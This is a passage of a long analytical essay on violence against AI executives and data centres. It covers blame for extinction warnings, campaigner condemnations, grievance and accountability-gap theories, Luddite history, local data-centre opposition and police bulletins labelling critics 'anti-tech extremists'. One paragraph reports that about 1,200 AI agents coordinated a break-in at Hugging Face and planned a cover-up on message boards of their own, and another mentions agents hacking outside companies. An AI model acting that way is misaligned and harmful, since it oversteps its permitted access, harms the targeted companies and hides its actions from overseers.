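Altman pointed to journalists, while Lehane and Krishnan pointed to campaigners. Platformer pointed to the executives, arguing that the people building AI had helped make the public dislike it by constantly saying it was imminent and dangerous. It is difficult to blame Yudkowsky's book without also blaming the 2023 statement that Altman signed. The statement calls extinction a risk, while the book says it will certainly follow if anyone builds superintelligence, and that certainty may be more likely to drive people to extremes. But then the complaint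 is about how confidently people warn, and some executives have been fairly confident too.

Krishnan's use of the word "logical" may itself do harm. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects posts that mock people who fear extinction for not being violent. One calls them cowards, and another asks a campaigner why she doesn't bomb a data centre. These posts present violence as the right response, which neither Altman's warnings nor Yudkowsky's do. If words can push an unstable person towards violence, these posts seem more likely to do so than a warning that comes with a condemnation of violence.

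Wright separates two issues that much of this argument confused. He thinks people aren't morally responsible for violence their words provoke if they didn't espouse it or mean to encourage it. But he still considers it legitimate to ask whether certain kinds of speech make violence more likely, partly because conscientious speakers may want to change what they say if so.

### What the campaigners replied

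The main groups condemned the attack within days. In the *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible." The institute has funded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages in about two years and that none explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events.

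PauseAI also argued that groups like itself make violence less likely, because frightened people look for something to do, and without a peaceful movement some would act alone with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had already found both PauseAI and Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at AI companies' offices. Stop AI said that he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

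In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed him in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she had earlier thrown out Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience.

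The groups can hardly be blamed for excluding such people, but exclusion protects the groups better than it protects the public, because it leaves those people in the isolation that PauseAI says is dangerous. No one can count the frightened people whom these groups have persuaded to write to a legislator instead of doing something worse, so it is hard to tell whether the groups reduce the risk overall. Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

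### Can a true warning be too dangerous to give?

Yudkowsky (2026) replied to the accusations in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that individual violence would not prevent extinction even if the danger is as great as he thinks. In his view, only a worldwide ban would help, with the specialised chips that run large AI systems collected in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He argues that if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one company, the others would buy its chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research, he argues, would save no one and would only delay extinction slightly.

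Such a ban would have to be backed by force. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and some critics treat this as a disguised call for violence. He answers that state force is different if the state announces the rules in advance and anyone can avoid the force by obeying them. Most people accept this distinction for taxes, which are also backed by state force, but a reader looking for permission to be violent might not.

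One reader commented on the essay that an attacker may think Altman is helping to cause the race to build AI, so removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky's point about replaceable executives partly answers this, and he adds that violence loses public and political sympathy, which would make a ban less likely. But a desperate person may disagree with these predictions about what works. The moral objection does not depend on them. Mowshowitz, who also fears extinction, says that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

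Yudkowsky rejects the demand that people stop giving such warnings. He ridicules the idea that AI can't be an extinction risk because somebody might use that belief to justify violence. He argues that whether superhuman AI would kill everyone depends on what it would be able and inclined to do, which the behaviour of a man in San Francisco doesn't affect. He also says important public speech shouldn't be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". Campaigners should ask their supporters to behave, he says, but can't be expected to succeed every time.

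This argument is correct but incomplete, and Abrams would accept much of it, since she also thinks companies must be transparent about risk. But a true warning can still make violence more likely, just as an honest forecast of job losses can. The disagreement is about whether the benefit of warning people outweighs the added risk of violence. If Yudkowsky is right about AI, a warning that might save everyone justifies a slightly higher risk. If he is badly wrong, the warning adds the same risk with little benefit. Whether people consider the warnings irresponsible therefore tends to depend on what they believe about AI, and research on attackers won't resolve that disagreement.

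Mowshowitz suggests a rule that both sides might accept. He thinks it is fine to say that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone will die, provided the speaker believes it, because that is a claim about cause and effect. But he wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think these statements are accurate. He writes that believing something is true is "not a full free pass". Personal condemnation does little to inform anyone about the danger and may help a violent person choose a target.

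### Is talk of extinction a form of advertising?

Some critics of the industry reject the warnings but think they help business, contrary to the complaint that they are too gloomy for it. Gizmodo described the executives' early warnings as a sales tactic as much as an earnest prediction, since executives told Congress how frightening AI was while selling it to the government.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. The industry presented its leaders as geniuses whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, and implied that AI is dangerous because of their genius. Journalists then defer to these leaders because they build the technology. Ball thinks Silicon Valley's leaders have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves,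 and he does not accuse them of lying.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also sets aside whether the executives are sincere. She says talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harms AI is already doing. Ng adds that large companies have a commercial motive, because they can use claims of danger to obstruct competitors who give their models away. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, asks why companies that expect extinction don't shut their systems down. They usually answer that competitors would carry on, which is coherent but also lets them keep making a profit.

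The warnings are probably not just promotion, since Ball himself mentions several people who gave them with nothing to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject in 2014, years before ChatGPT, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about it regularly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Yudkowsky does have a book to sell, but he wants to make the AI companies' main project illegal, so he is unlikely to be promoting it.

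Since the summer, outsiders have also had evidence to draw on, not only speculation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a break-in at the technology company Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

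The industry also does not behave as though warnings of catastrophe are reliably good for business. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during September's warnings. Platformer quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders have been promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, though he accepts that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

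Allies of the Trump administration have attacked the warnings about AI both as a calculated manoeuvre and as the product of a sincere and cultish ideology, two accusations that don't fit together well. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, made the first accusation in mid-September, when he dismissed the panic as a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The second appeared a week later in a memo circulating in the White House, which attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, for having "built the AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the memo named Amodei as one of the movement's founders, although he denies belonging to it.

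Promotion may well explain why some executives warn so often and why reporters listen to them, but it can't explain the warnings as a whole. It also matters less to the question of violence than one might expect, because frightened listeners react to what they believe, whatever the speaker's motive. The executives' commercial interest probably makes things worse in one respect. A scientist who warns of extinction and resigns gives people a reason to be afraid, but an executive who keeps building AI after giving the same warning also gives them a reason to be angry with him. Abrams seems to have this in mind when she says that companies should back up their warnings with careful development, which she thinks competition prevents.

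### Warnings that come with a remedy

The 2023 statement asked the world to take the risk of extinction seriously but didn't propose any action. Later warnings were more specific. On 28 July 2026, the day after the George Washington University webinar, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all called for a slowdown after AI agents had hacked outside companies. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still opposed a general pause but proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

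There is good reason to expect warnings to be safer when they give people a law to support, because frightened people then have some hope that lawful methods will work. Conversely, Abrams (2026) writes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that when people hear that AI threatens their existence and see no safeguards, and the democratic process is slow, some may feel they have to act themselves. She suggests that temporary bans on new data centres, which fourteen states were considering in June, might relieve some of the pressure.

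But a remedy helps only if people think they might get it. Platformer points out that Altman called for democratic control of AI while OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill and supported an Illinois bill limiting its liability for serious harm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright sees no reason to attribute the attack more to Yudkowsky's arguments than to the perception that rich people are keeping such arguments from getting a fair hearing. An executive who asks for a law and then pays to defeat it may do more to convince people that legal methods are useless than one who never mentioned a law.

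Another problem is that a treaty might take too long to negotiate. Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and any lawful remedy becomes less reassuring as the warning grows more urgent. Moreno-Gama had also spent about two years on the server of a group whose whole purpose is to offer a lawful remedy. Abrams doesn't distinguish warnings that offer a remedy from those that don't, since one of her examples of apocalyptic talk is Anthropic's proposal to slow AI down. Adding a remedy may lower people's approval of violence, but that is only a reasonable guess until researchers test it.

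### How to tell this view from the evangelism view

The same executives promote AI and warn about it, so knowing that an attacker listened to one of them gives little evidence of which message had an effect. The attacker's fears are better evidence. If evangelism is to blame, we would expect attackers to talk about lost work, humiliation, other people's wealth and a future they had no say in. If catastrophe warnings are to blame, we would expect them to talk about the death of humanity and a duty to prevent it, and to target people who develop advanced AI rather than, for example, a warehouse that has replaced its staff with robots.

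Only one of the two April attacks seems connected to warnings of catastrophe. The suspect in the Altman case had written about humanity's extinction, but the note at the Indianapolis councilman's home read only "no data centers", which suggests neither catastrophe warnings nor AI evangelism. Fortune (2026) observed that hostility to AI among the wider public also extends well beyond people who fear extinction.

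Stated fears are imperfect evidence, because an angry man may adopt whichever justification sounds noblest. Even if he sincerely fears extinction, he may have got that fear from Altman, from Yudkowsky or from a film, so investigators would also need to know what he had read and when he became angry. But a pattern across many cases would be hard to dismiss. Such a pattern could test Mowshowitz's prediction that, over several years, most of the worry about violence by people concerned about AI will have nothing to do with existential risk.

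## The view that unanswered harms feed violence

Much of the anger about AI comes from people's own experience rather than from anything an executive or a campaigner has said. A town gets a data centre it didn't want, or a graduate applies for two hundred jobs and hears nothing. On the structural view, losses like these lead to violence when people can find no lawful way to put them right, and rhetoric matters much less.

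Veilleux-Lepage's April article gives the fullest version of this view. He complained that research on AI and terrorism treated AI only as a tool that extremists use or might later use, and that governments can use against them. He thought researchers were ignoring how AI affects jobs, institutions and private life, and so the conditions in which some people turn violent. In his reading, earlier attackers of technology, from the Luddites to Kaczynski, saw a technology doing concentrated harm, thought institutions would not help them, and could find visible people or buildings to hold responsible.

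### How AI produces a grievance

The economic grievances in his framework include lost status as well as lost income. He cites research by Gidron and Hall, who found that a perceived fall in social status predicts support for the radical right better than material position does. A translator whose work is taken over by software loses income, and may also conclude that her skill was worth less than she had thought.

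His starkest example of a grievance about state power is Lavender, a system that Israel's military reportedly used to mark about 37,000 Palestinians for killing. A person reportedly had about 20 seconds to approve each target. The military denies that any kill list exists. The personal grievances include deaths, such as the 2024 suicide of a 14-year-old after long conversations with a companion chatbot.

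According to the article, AI can create a grievance that would not otherwise exist, as in the case of the chatbot and the boy's family. It can also amplify an old one, such as the resentment people felt towards benefits offices long before those offices used software. Finally, it can give scattered complaints a common focus. Data centres do this especially well, because people who worry about water, hate surveillance or have lost work to a machine can all object to the same building.

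This makes the framework broad, perhaps too broad. If AI only has to provide a focus, almost any discontent can become an AI grievance, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the framework. The framework also implies that removing the AI would sometimes leave people just as angry about something else.

### A refused benefit

The accountability gap is easiest to understand through an example Veilleux-Lepage mentions only in passing, an algorithm refusing a benefits claim. Suppose a warehouse worker with an injured back applies for disability payments, and a computer scores his claim and rejects it. He phones the office, but the clerk can't see why the system refused him and has no power to overrule it. Her manager says the agency bought the system from a contractor. The contractor says it built what the agency ordered and that the agency chose the cut-off score. The engineers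 designed the system months before he hurt his back and have never heard of him. He can appeal, but the hearing is seven months away and he has rent to pay before then.

Everyone he talks to may be telling the truth. He has suffered a serious harm and can't find anybody who decided to inflict it. Most people in his position borrow money, look for a lawyer or give up. Veilleux-Lepage worries about the rare person who keeps looking for someone to blame and settles on whoever he can see. That might be the clerk, a politician who praised the system, or the chief executive of an AI company that had nothing to do with it. If the executive has bodyguards, he may instead target a local official who has none, which Veilleux-Lepage calls a substitution effect.

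He distinguishes this accountability gap, where nobody is responsible, from what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures. The clerk is in that position if her employer disciplines her for the refusal.

Veilleux-Lepage says that the gap distinguishes grievances about AI from grievances about earlier technology, but it is much older than AI. In John Steinbeck's 1939 novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man whose tractor is about to knock down his house. The driver tells him that the orders came from the bank, and that the bank gets its orders from the East. The farmer asks whom he can shoot. Large organisations have long been able to divide a decision among so many people that nobody seems to have made it. With AI, this may happen more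 often and affect more people, which would be a difference of degree.

Somebody is also usually responsible. An official signed the contract for the benefits software, and another decided that clerks couldn't overrule it. The worker can't find out their names by telephone, but a court or an inquiry could. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used an automated calculation, much cruder than AI, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Some of them sued, the government conceded that the debts were unlawful and refunded them, and in 2023 a royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name. No campaign of political violence followed, although the process took years and the distress was severe. This gives some support to the idea that working institutions prevent violence, but it is also a reminder that people put up with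 a great deal of unanswered harm without attacking anybody.

### Speed, and whether anyone will help

The tempo problem is that AI spreads faster than the institutions that would normally help him can adapt. Societies have absorbed earlier technologies through regulators, labour law, welfare, schools and professional licensing, which take years or decades to change. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its launch in November 2022, whereas electricity took several decades to reach nearly every American home. Veilleux-Lepage cites a Stanford report that 78 per cent of organisations used AI in 2024, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. He argues that when disruption moves faster than institutions, people conclude, often correctly, that lawful channels are closed to them.

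He thinks the tempo problem contributes to violence indirectly, because speed might lead people to conclude that they have few alternatives left. He calls this conclusion the single most consistent precondition for moving from grievance to violence, so his whole theory depends on it. The accountability gap explains whom people attack, but someone with a lawyer and a hearing next week has much less reason to attack anyone.

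Lubrano's book similarly treats the Luddites' campaign as a rational response to losing their livelihoods without redress. Veilleux-Lepage also draws on Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements in different countries. Rucht found that governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while movements became more radical where governments dismissed or repressed them. After police killed one demonstrator and injured more than 100 at a 1977 protest against the Superphénix reactor in France, parts of a peaceful movement turned to sabotage.

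Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, gives a more recent example in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*. New York's taxi and rideshare drivers faced replacement by robotaxis, but their 28,000-member union lobbied until the state withdrew a robotaxi proposal and the city let a testing permit lapse. The drivers carried out no attacks. Lundberg contrasts them with new graduates, who have almost no organisation to represent them. He thinks the lack of organisation keeps graduates quiet for now, apart from booing AI's promoters at graduation ceremonies, but that they could become dangerous if someone organised them around the belief that the system will never help them.

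That last step complicates his argument, because it means organisation can lead to violence as well as prevent it. He says that organisation usually prevents violence "at least at first", and how long that lasts depends a great deal on whether the organisation wins anything.

### Abrams on trust and money

In June 2026, Abrams applied the same reasoning to American politics, arguing that the public can no longer tell where the government ends and the technology industry begins. President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI rules on his first day back in office. Musk ran a government department created to cut bureaucracy, and in May 2026 several technology executives accompanied Trump to China. People who want the government to restrain AI companies may conclude that they are asking the companies to restrain themselves. Abrams writes that when people lose trust in the system, violence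 can seem to some of them like the only answer.

Abrams supports this with four figures, most of which measure something slightly different from what a reader might assume. The first is that only 17 per cent of Americans in 2025 trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time. This comes from a long-running Pew Research Center question that doesn't mention technology. Abrams acknowledges that this trust has been falling for decades, so AI can't have caused most of the decline. She also cites polling in which 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, among the lowest levels in the world. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that people trust the government less on AI than on other things.

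Her figure of 15 per cent for trust in AI companies comes from the Anthropic Public Record, a survey series by one of those companies. Respondents said whether they trusted the companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Someone could think OpenAI is honest and still say no because they would rather Congress decided.

The $50 million lobbying figure comes from *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025), an analysis for the campaign group Issue One. Minkin added up what seven of the largest technology companies reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. The total works out at nearly $400,000 for each day Congress sat and covers all their lobbying, not just lobbying on AI. Issue One (2026) later counted $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later one covers 11 companies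 and their trade associations. Those same organisations had spent about 10 per cent less a year earlier.

The figures show that many Americans have some reason to doubt that the government will protect them from AI companies, but they can't show that this doubt leads to violence.

### What the Luddites tried first

The Luddites are the usual historical test of this view. According to the Lowy Institute, they were skilled workers who first sought negotiation, regulation and protection, and some of them began breaking machines only after these efforts repeatedly failed.

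This describes the cloth finishers of Yorkshire well. They spent years petitioning Parliament to enforce old laws against machines that threatened their trade, and in 1809 Parliament repealed the laws instead. Trade unions were illegal, and in early 1812 the finishers began smashing machines.

The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who started the movement in 1811, fit this view less well. The knitting frame was more than two centuries old by then, and they objected mainly to how employers were using it: they hired untrained workers, produced shoddy goods and drove down pay. Parliament had rejected a bill to regulate the trade in 1779. But the knitters' best-known appeal to Parliament came in 1812, after they had destroyed nearly 1,000 frames in three months. The House of Commons passed a bill, but the House of Lords rejected it. Petitioning and machine-breaking happened during the same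 period and probably involved some of the same people.

Historians disagree about what the Luddites wanted. Eric Hobsbawm, who coined the phrase "collective bargaining by riot" in 1952, thought machine-breaking was a sensible way to put pressure on employers when workers couldn't easily strike. E. P. Thompson argued that some Luddites had revolutionary aims. Malcolm Thomis, writing in 1970, saw an industrial dispute and doubted the evidence for a planned uprising. Better pay and a few rules might have satisfied nearly everyone if Hobsbawm and Thomis are right, but some Luddites would have carried on if Thompson is.

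It is also unclear why the violence stopped. Veilleux-Lepage writes that it appears to have receded where governments eventually introduced regulation and welfare, though he admits that the record is contested. But the main wave of Luddism was over by early 1813, twenty years before Britain's first effective factory law. Before it ended, the government had sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties, made frame-breaking a capital crime and hanged seventeen men at York. Trade had also begun to recover. The Luddites are therefore better evidence that violence can follow ignored petitions than that granting petitions ends violence. They are also a selected case, because few people remember the trades that petitioned, failed and did not turn to violence.

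### Are the harms real?

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their study's title nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

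So there may be a real loss, but it falls on a particular group and mostly consists of jobs that employers never offered. This widens the accountability gap compared with redundancies. A dismissed worker can name the company that dismissed him, but a graduate whom nobody hires can't tell whether the cause was AI, interest rates or his own CV, and he has nobody to appeal to. He may blame AI wrongly, or fail to blame it when he should. Veilleux-Lepage allows for this by saying that a perceived grievance can be as potent as a real one.

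The harms from data centres are more visible but also hard to measure. Veilleux-Lepage cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022 and might approach 1,050 by the end of 2026, which would rank them fifth among countries in electricity use. The estimate covers all data centres, not only those used for AI, and can't explain why a household's bill went up. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) says only that many people blame data centres for rising power prices. This is plausible because a large facility often needs new transmission lines and substations, and other customers may pay for part of them. How much they pay depends on local regulators, and fuel costs and grid repairs also affect their bills.

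The effect on water supplies varies even more from place to place. The article repeats a United Nations estimate that AI infrastructure may soon consume six times as much water as Denmark, but a global total is little help in judging the effect on one town's reservoir. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) notes that operators are promoting cooling systems that reuse water, and that critics think even these can strain local supplies at the scale of a large AI campus. Residents often can't check either claim before their council votes.

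### How closed are the channels?

People who object to a data centre have fairly open channels for opposing it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Maine came within one vote in its House of becoming the first state to ban new data centres. According to TechSpot, Data Center Watch counted 45 such projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, more than half of the large developments it had begun tracking in that period. By then it had found 843 opposition groups in 49 states.

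The category "blocked or delayed" overstates opponents' success because it includes data centres that open late despite their neighbours' opposition. In February, Axios reported that the research firm Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects and that most of the others in difficulty were late. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives a stricter count by the climate company Relae, which found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects between July and September, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of these and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

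On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and in Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four proposals to rezone residential land. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and measures on data centres are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, people in those places would find it hard to say that they had not been consulted.

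The issue also affected some elections for office. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Indiana, Tiffany Stoner said data centres had helped her beat a sitting state representative (Gerber, 2026, *How the data center debate impacted Indiana's election*). Winning candidates aren't the best judges of why they won, and most Indiana voters opposed data centres but few ranked them as their top concern (Cassel, 2026, *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day*). The publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly, which suggests that political spending achieves less than one might fear from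 Abrams's figures.

Opponents can often keep a data centre out of their town, but they have not stopped the industry from building elsewhere. Investment in American data centres was 22 per cent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Industrial Info (2026) lists 2,441 that developers plan to start between January 2026 and December 2028.

The channels are also much narrower for other harms. Councils control land use and residents can vote on it, but nobody held a ballot on whether an employer should stop hiring junior staff or a benefits agency should use an algorithm. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), both parties in Washington broadly agreed that Congress needed to set more rules for AI, but federal legislation had stalled by June 2026, by which time AI-focused political committees had spent $43.3 million on congressional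 races. Transformer thought the November results had made strong legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. A zoning decision in Ohio would also do little to reassure someone who fears extinction, as the suspect in the Altman case did.

### Feeling shut out while winning

Someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councilman, six days after the end of a record first quarter for blocked data centre projects. Opponents of data centres had never been more successful, so the timing would be strange if violence simply resulted from people having no other way to be heard.

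The Indianapolis case suggests how both things can be true. Gibson had supported a data centre in his district less than a week before the shooting, despite protests from residents. For an opponent in that neighbourhood, protest had just failed, and the cancellation of a project in Virginia did not change that. Yet others with the same complaint were already turning to elections. That same month, organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors to expect opposition at the next election, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

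They then made progress. *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in July, after months of protests at city meetings, the council's president said she would seek a moratorium on new approvals. *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks* (Fenwick, 2026) reports that in December a developer withdrew its request for $113 million in tax breaks for a $2 billion campus near Irvington, leaving the project's future unclear. Anyone who decided in April that lawful opposition was useless was wrong, though this was not obvious at the time.

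People can therefore feel shut out of decisions even when they have considerable influence. They judge by their own case and form a view early, while councils and courts are slow. They also hear what powerful people say about them. Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", as Uko (2026) reported in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. A resident who heard that might well doubt that the federal government would listen to her, even in a quarter when opponents held up 45 projects.

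Veilleux-Lepage can defend his theory by saying that what counts is whether people feel shut out, but the theory then becomes difficult to refute because it can explain violence both where opponents lose and where they win. Researchers could make it easier to test by counting threats against officials in towns that refused a data centre and in similar towns that approved one. Threats may be common enough for this comparison, though attacks are too rare. If officials received just as many threats where opponents had won, closed channels for complaint would look much less important.

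### What talk adds to a harm

If perception matters this much, it is hard to leave what people are told out of the explanation. People come to believe that every lawful channel is closed because somebody tells them so, not through direct experience. An executive who says that nobody can stop AI is telling them this with unusual authority.

One of Veilleux-Lepage's own examples shows that a story can sometimes lead to violence without any underlying injury, which fits poorly with a theory that puts injuries first. In 2020, people destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in the United Kingdom because of a false theory, spread quickly on social media, that 5G signals were connected with Covid-19. He reasonably concludes that AI is a more serious case, because some of the harms people blame on it are real.

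He gives words a central role in one grievance, the fear of extinction. Since that harm hasn't happened, he writes, its power to mobilise people depends entirely on whether they find the threat credible and think the legitimate alternatives are closed. He adds that Senate testimony and public statements by the chief executives of AI companies describe the threat. Someone who believes that nobody else will act can use these statements to justify violence without distorting them.

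Talk more plausibly amplifies the other grievances than causes them. If every AI executive stopped giving interviews, the man with the injured back would still have no payment and a hearing seven months away, but he would be less likely to know the name of a chief executive who had nothing to do with his case.

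## The view that the threat label is used against lawful critics

Veilleux-Lepage and Abrams disagree about what drives people to anti-tech extremism, but both find the category useful. Some critics of the AI industry think the category does more to discredit peaceful opponents than to explain violence.

*Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in July 2026, argues that the industry's defenders treat separate complaints about scarce water, lost jobs, surveillance and corporate power as a single obstacle to progress. It calls anti-tech extremism an "absurdly broad category" and a shortcut to silencing AI's critics.

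A council that refuses a data centre because its voters oppose it is doing its job. But if officials see those voters as a security problem, they may try to manage the objections instead of answering them. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for treating a political dispute as a security threat. Ole Wæver, the Danish political scientist who introduced the term, argued that calling something a threat is itself a political act. The speaker claims that the survival of something valuable is at stake and asks for measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. This succeeds only if the audience agrees.

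Wæver's account suggests testing Jacobin's argument by asking whether officials have only described opposition to AI as a threat or have also taken measures against lawful critics that they couldn't otherwise have justified.

### What the police wrote

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, which are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into ...* (2026) describes the documents as a sign that the agencies were turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists". The term recurs throughout the documents but had not yet appeared in any public material, according to Turning Point's *US Law Enforcement Prepares for "Anti-Tech" Unrest* (2026). People the agencies might label this way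 therefore had no chance to dispute the term's definition.

According to the security news site SOFX, analysts at New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that the disruption AI might bring over the next five years could fuel "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and anti-tech violence, especially in big cities. This is one of the broadest forecasts, and it is so cautious that nobody could prove it wrong for years. It also presents mass protest mainly as a possible source of violence, although most protests don't turn violent.

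SOFX also quotes a fusion centre in western Pennsylvania, whose analysts listed state-sponsored groups, criminals, "homegrown violent extremists" and environmental extremists as people who might target data centres. The list groups people by their target, which is sensible for a security manager who has to keep all of them out. Lubrano, however, defines anti-tech extremism by the belief that technology must go, which a thief who breaks into a data centre for money doesn't hold. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* (2026) reports critics' fears that the agencies' approach could lead to surveillance and the criminalisation of peaceful opposition.

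The clearest example is a bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The Intercept made it public in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026). The centre's analysts appear to have written it on 4 December 2025, four months before the attack on Altman's home, and they shared it with police agencies across the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer could not independently verify the document (*Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could ...*, 2026). About three of the bulletin's 13 pages are about data centres.

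The analysts judged that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres near Philadelphia. They had "medium confidence" in the potential for attacks and acknowledged having no specific information about plans. Their sources were news articles, a journal article and Department of Homeland Security reports based on public information.

Much of the evidence consisted of online posts. One user wanted to "burn down" data centres. An anarchist blog urged a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. There was also a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centres. The analysts said commenters on a local copy of the meme had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre as a potential target, but The Intercept found other copies unconnected to any particular building.

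Some of this deserved police attention. A comment that names a building as a target is more worrying than a joke about a novel, even if the commenter is probably just showing off. But the analysts also mentioned attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear material, which led Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, to question the quality of their sources.

### Boycotts and electricity bills as warning signs

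The most troubling part of the bulletin is its list of "indicators of an increased threat in the short term". The list includes small acts of vandalism, but also online calls for a boycott, "extensive criticism of higher utility bills", and "more disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects.

Anger about a project probably precedes most attacks on it, so an analyst would be wrong to ignore anger. But most anger is never followed by an attack. Data Center Watch had found 843 local opposition groups by the middle of 2026, and the most prominent act of violence over a data centre was the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. Even if the gunman turned out to belong to one of those groups, police who had regarded all of them as dangerous because they protested would have been wrong about the other 842.

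Complaints about electricity bills are even less useful as a warning sign. The Intercept cites a Gallup poll in which seven out of ten Americans opposed having data centres nearby. If most people show a warning sign, it can't help anyone find the few who might be violent. It could also mislead analysts, who would see the threat growing whenever protests grew, even if nobody had attacked anything.

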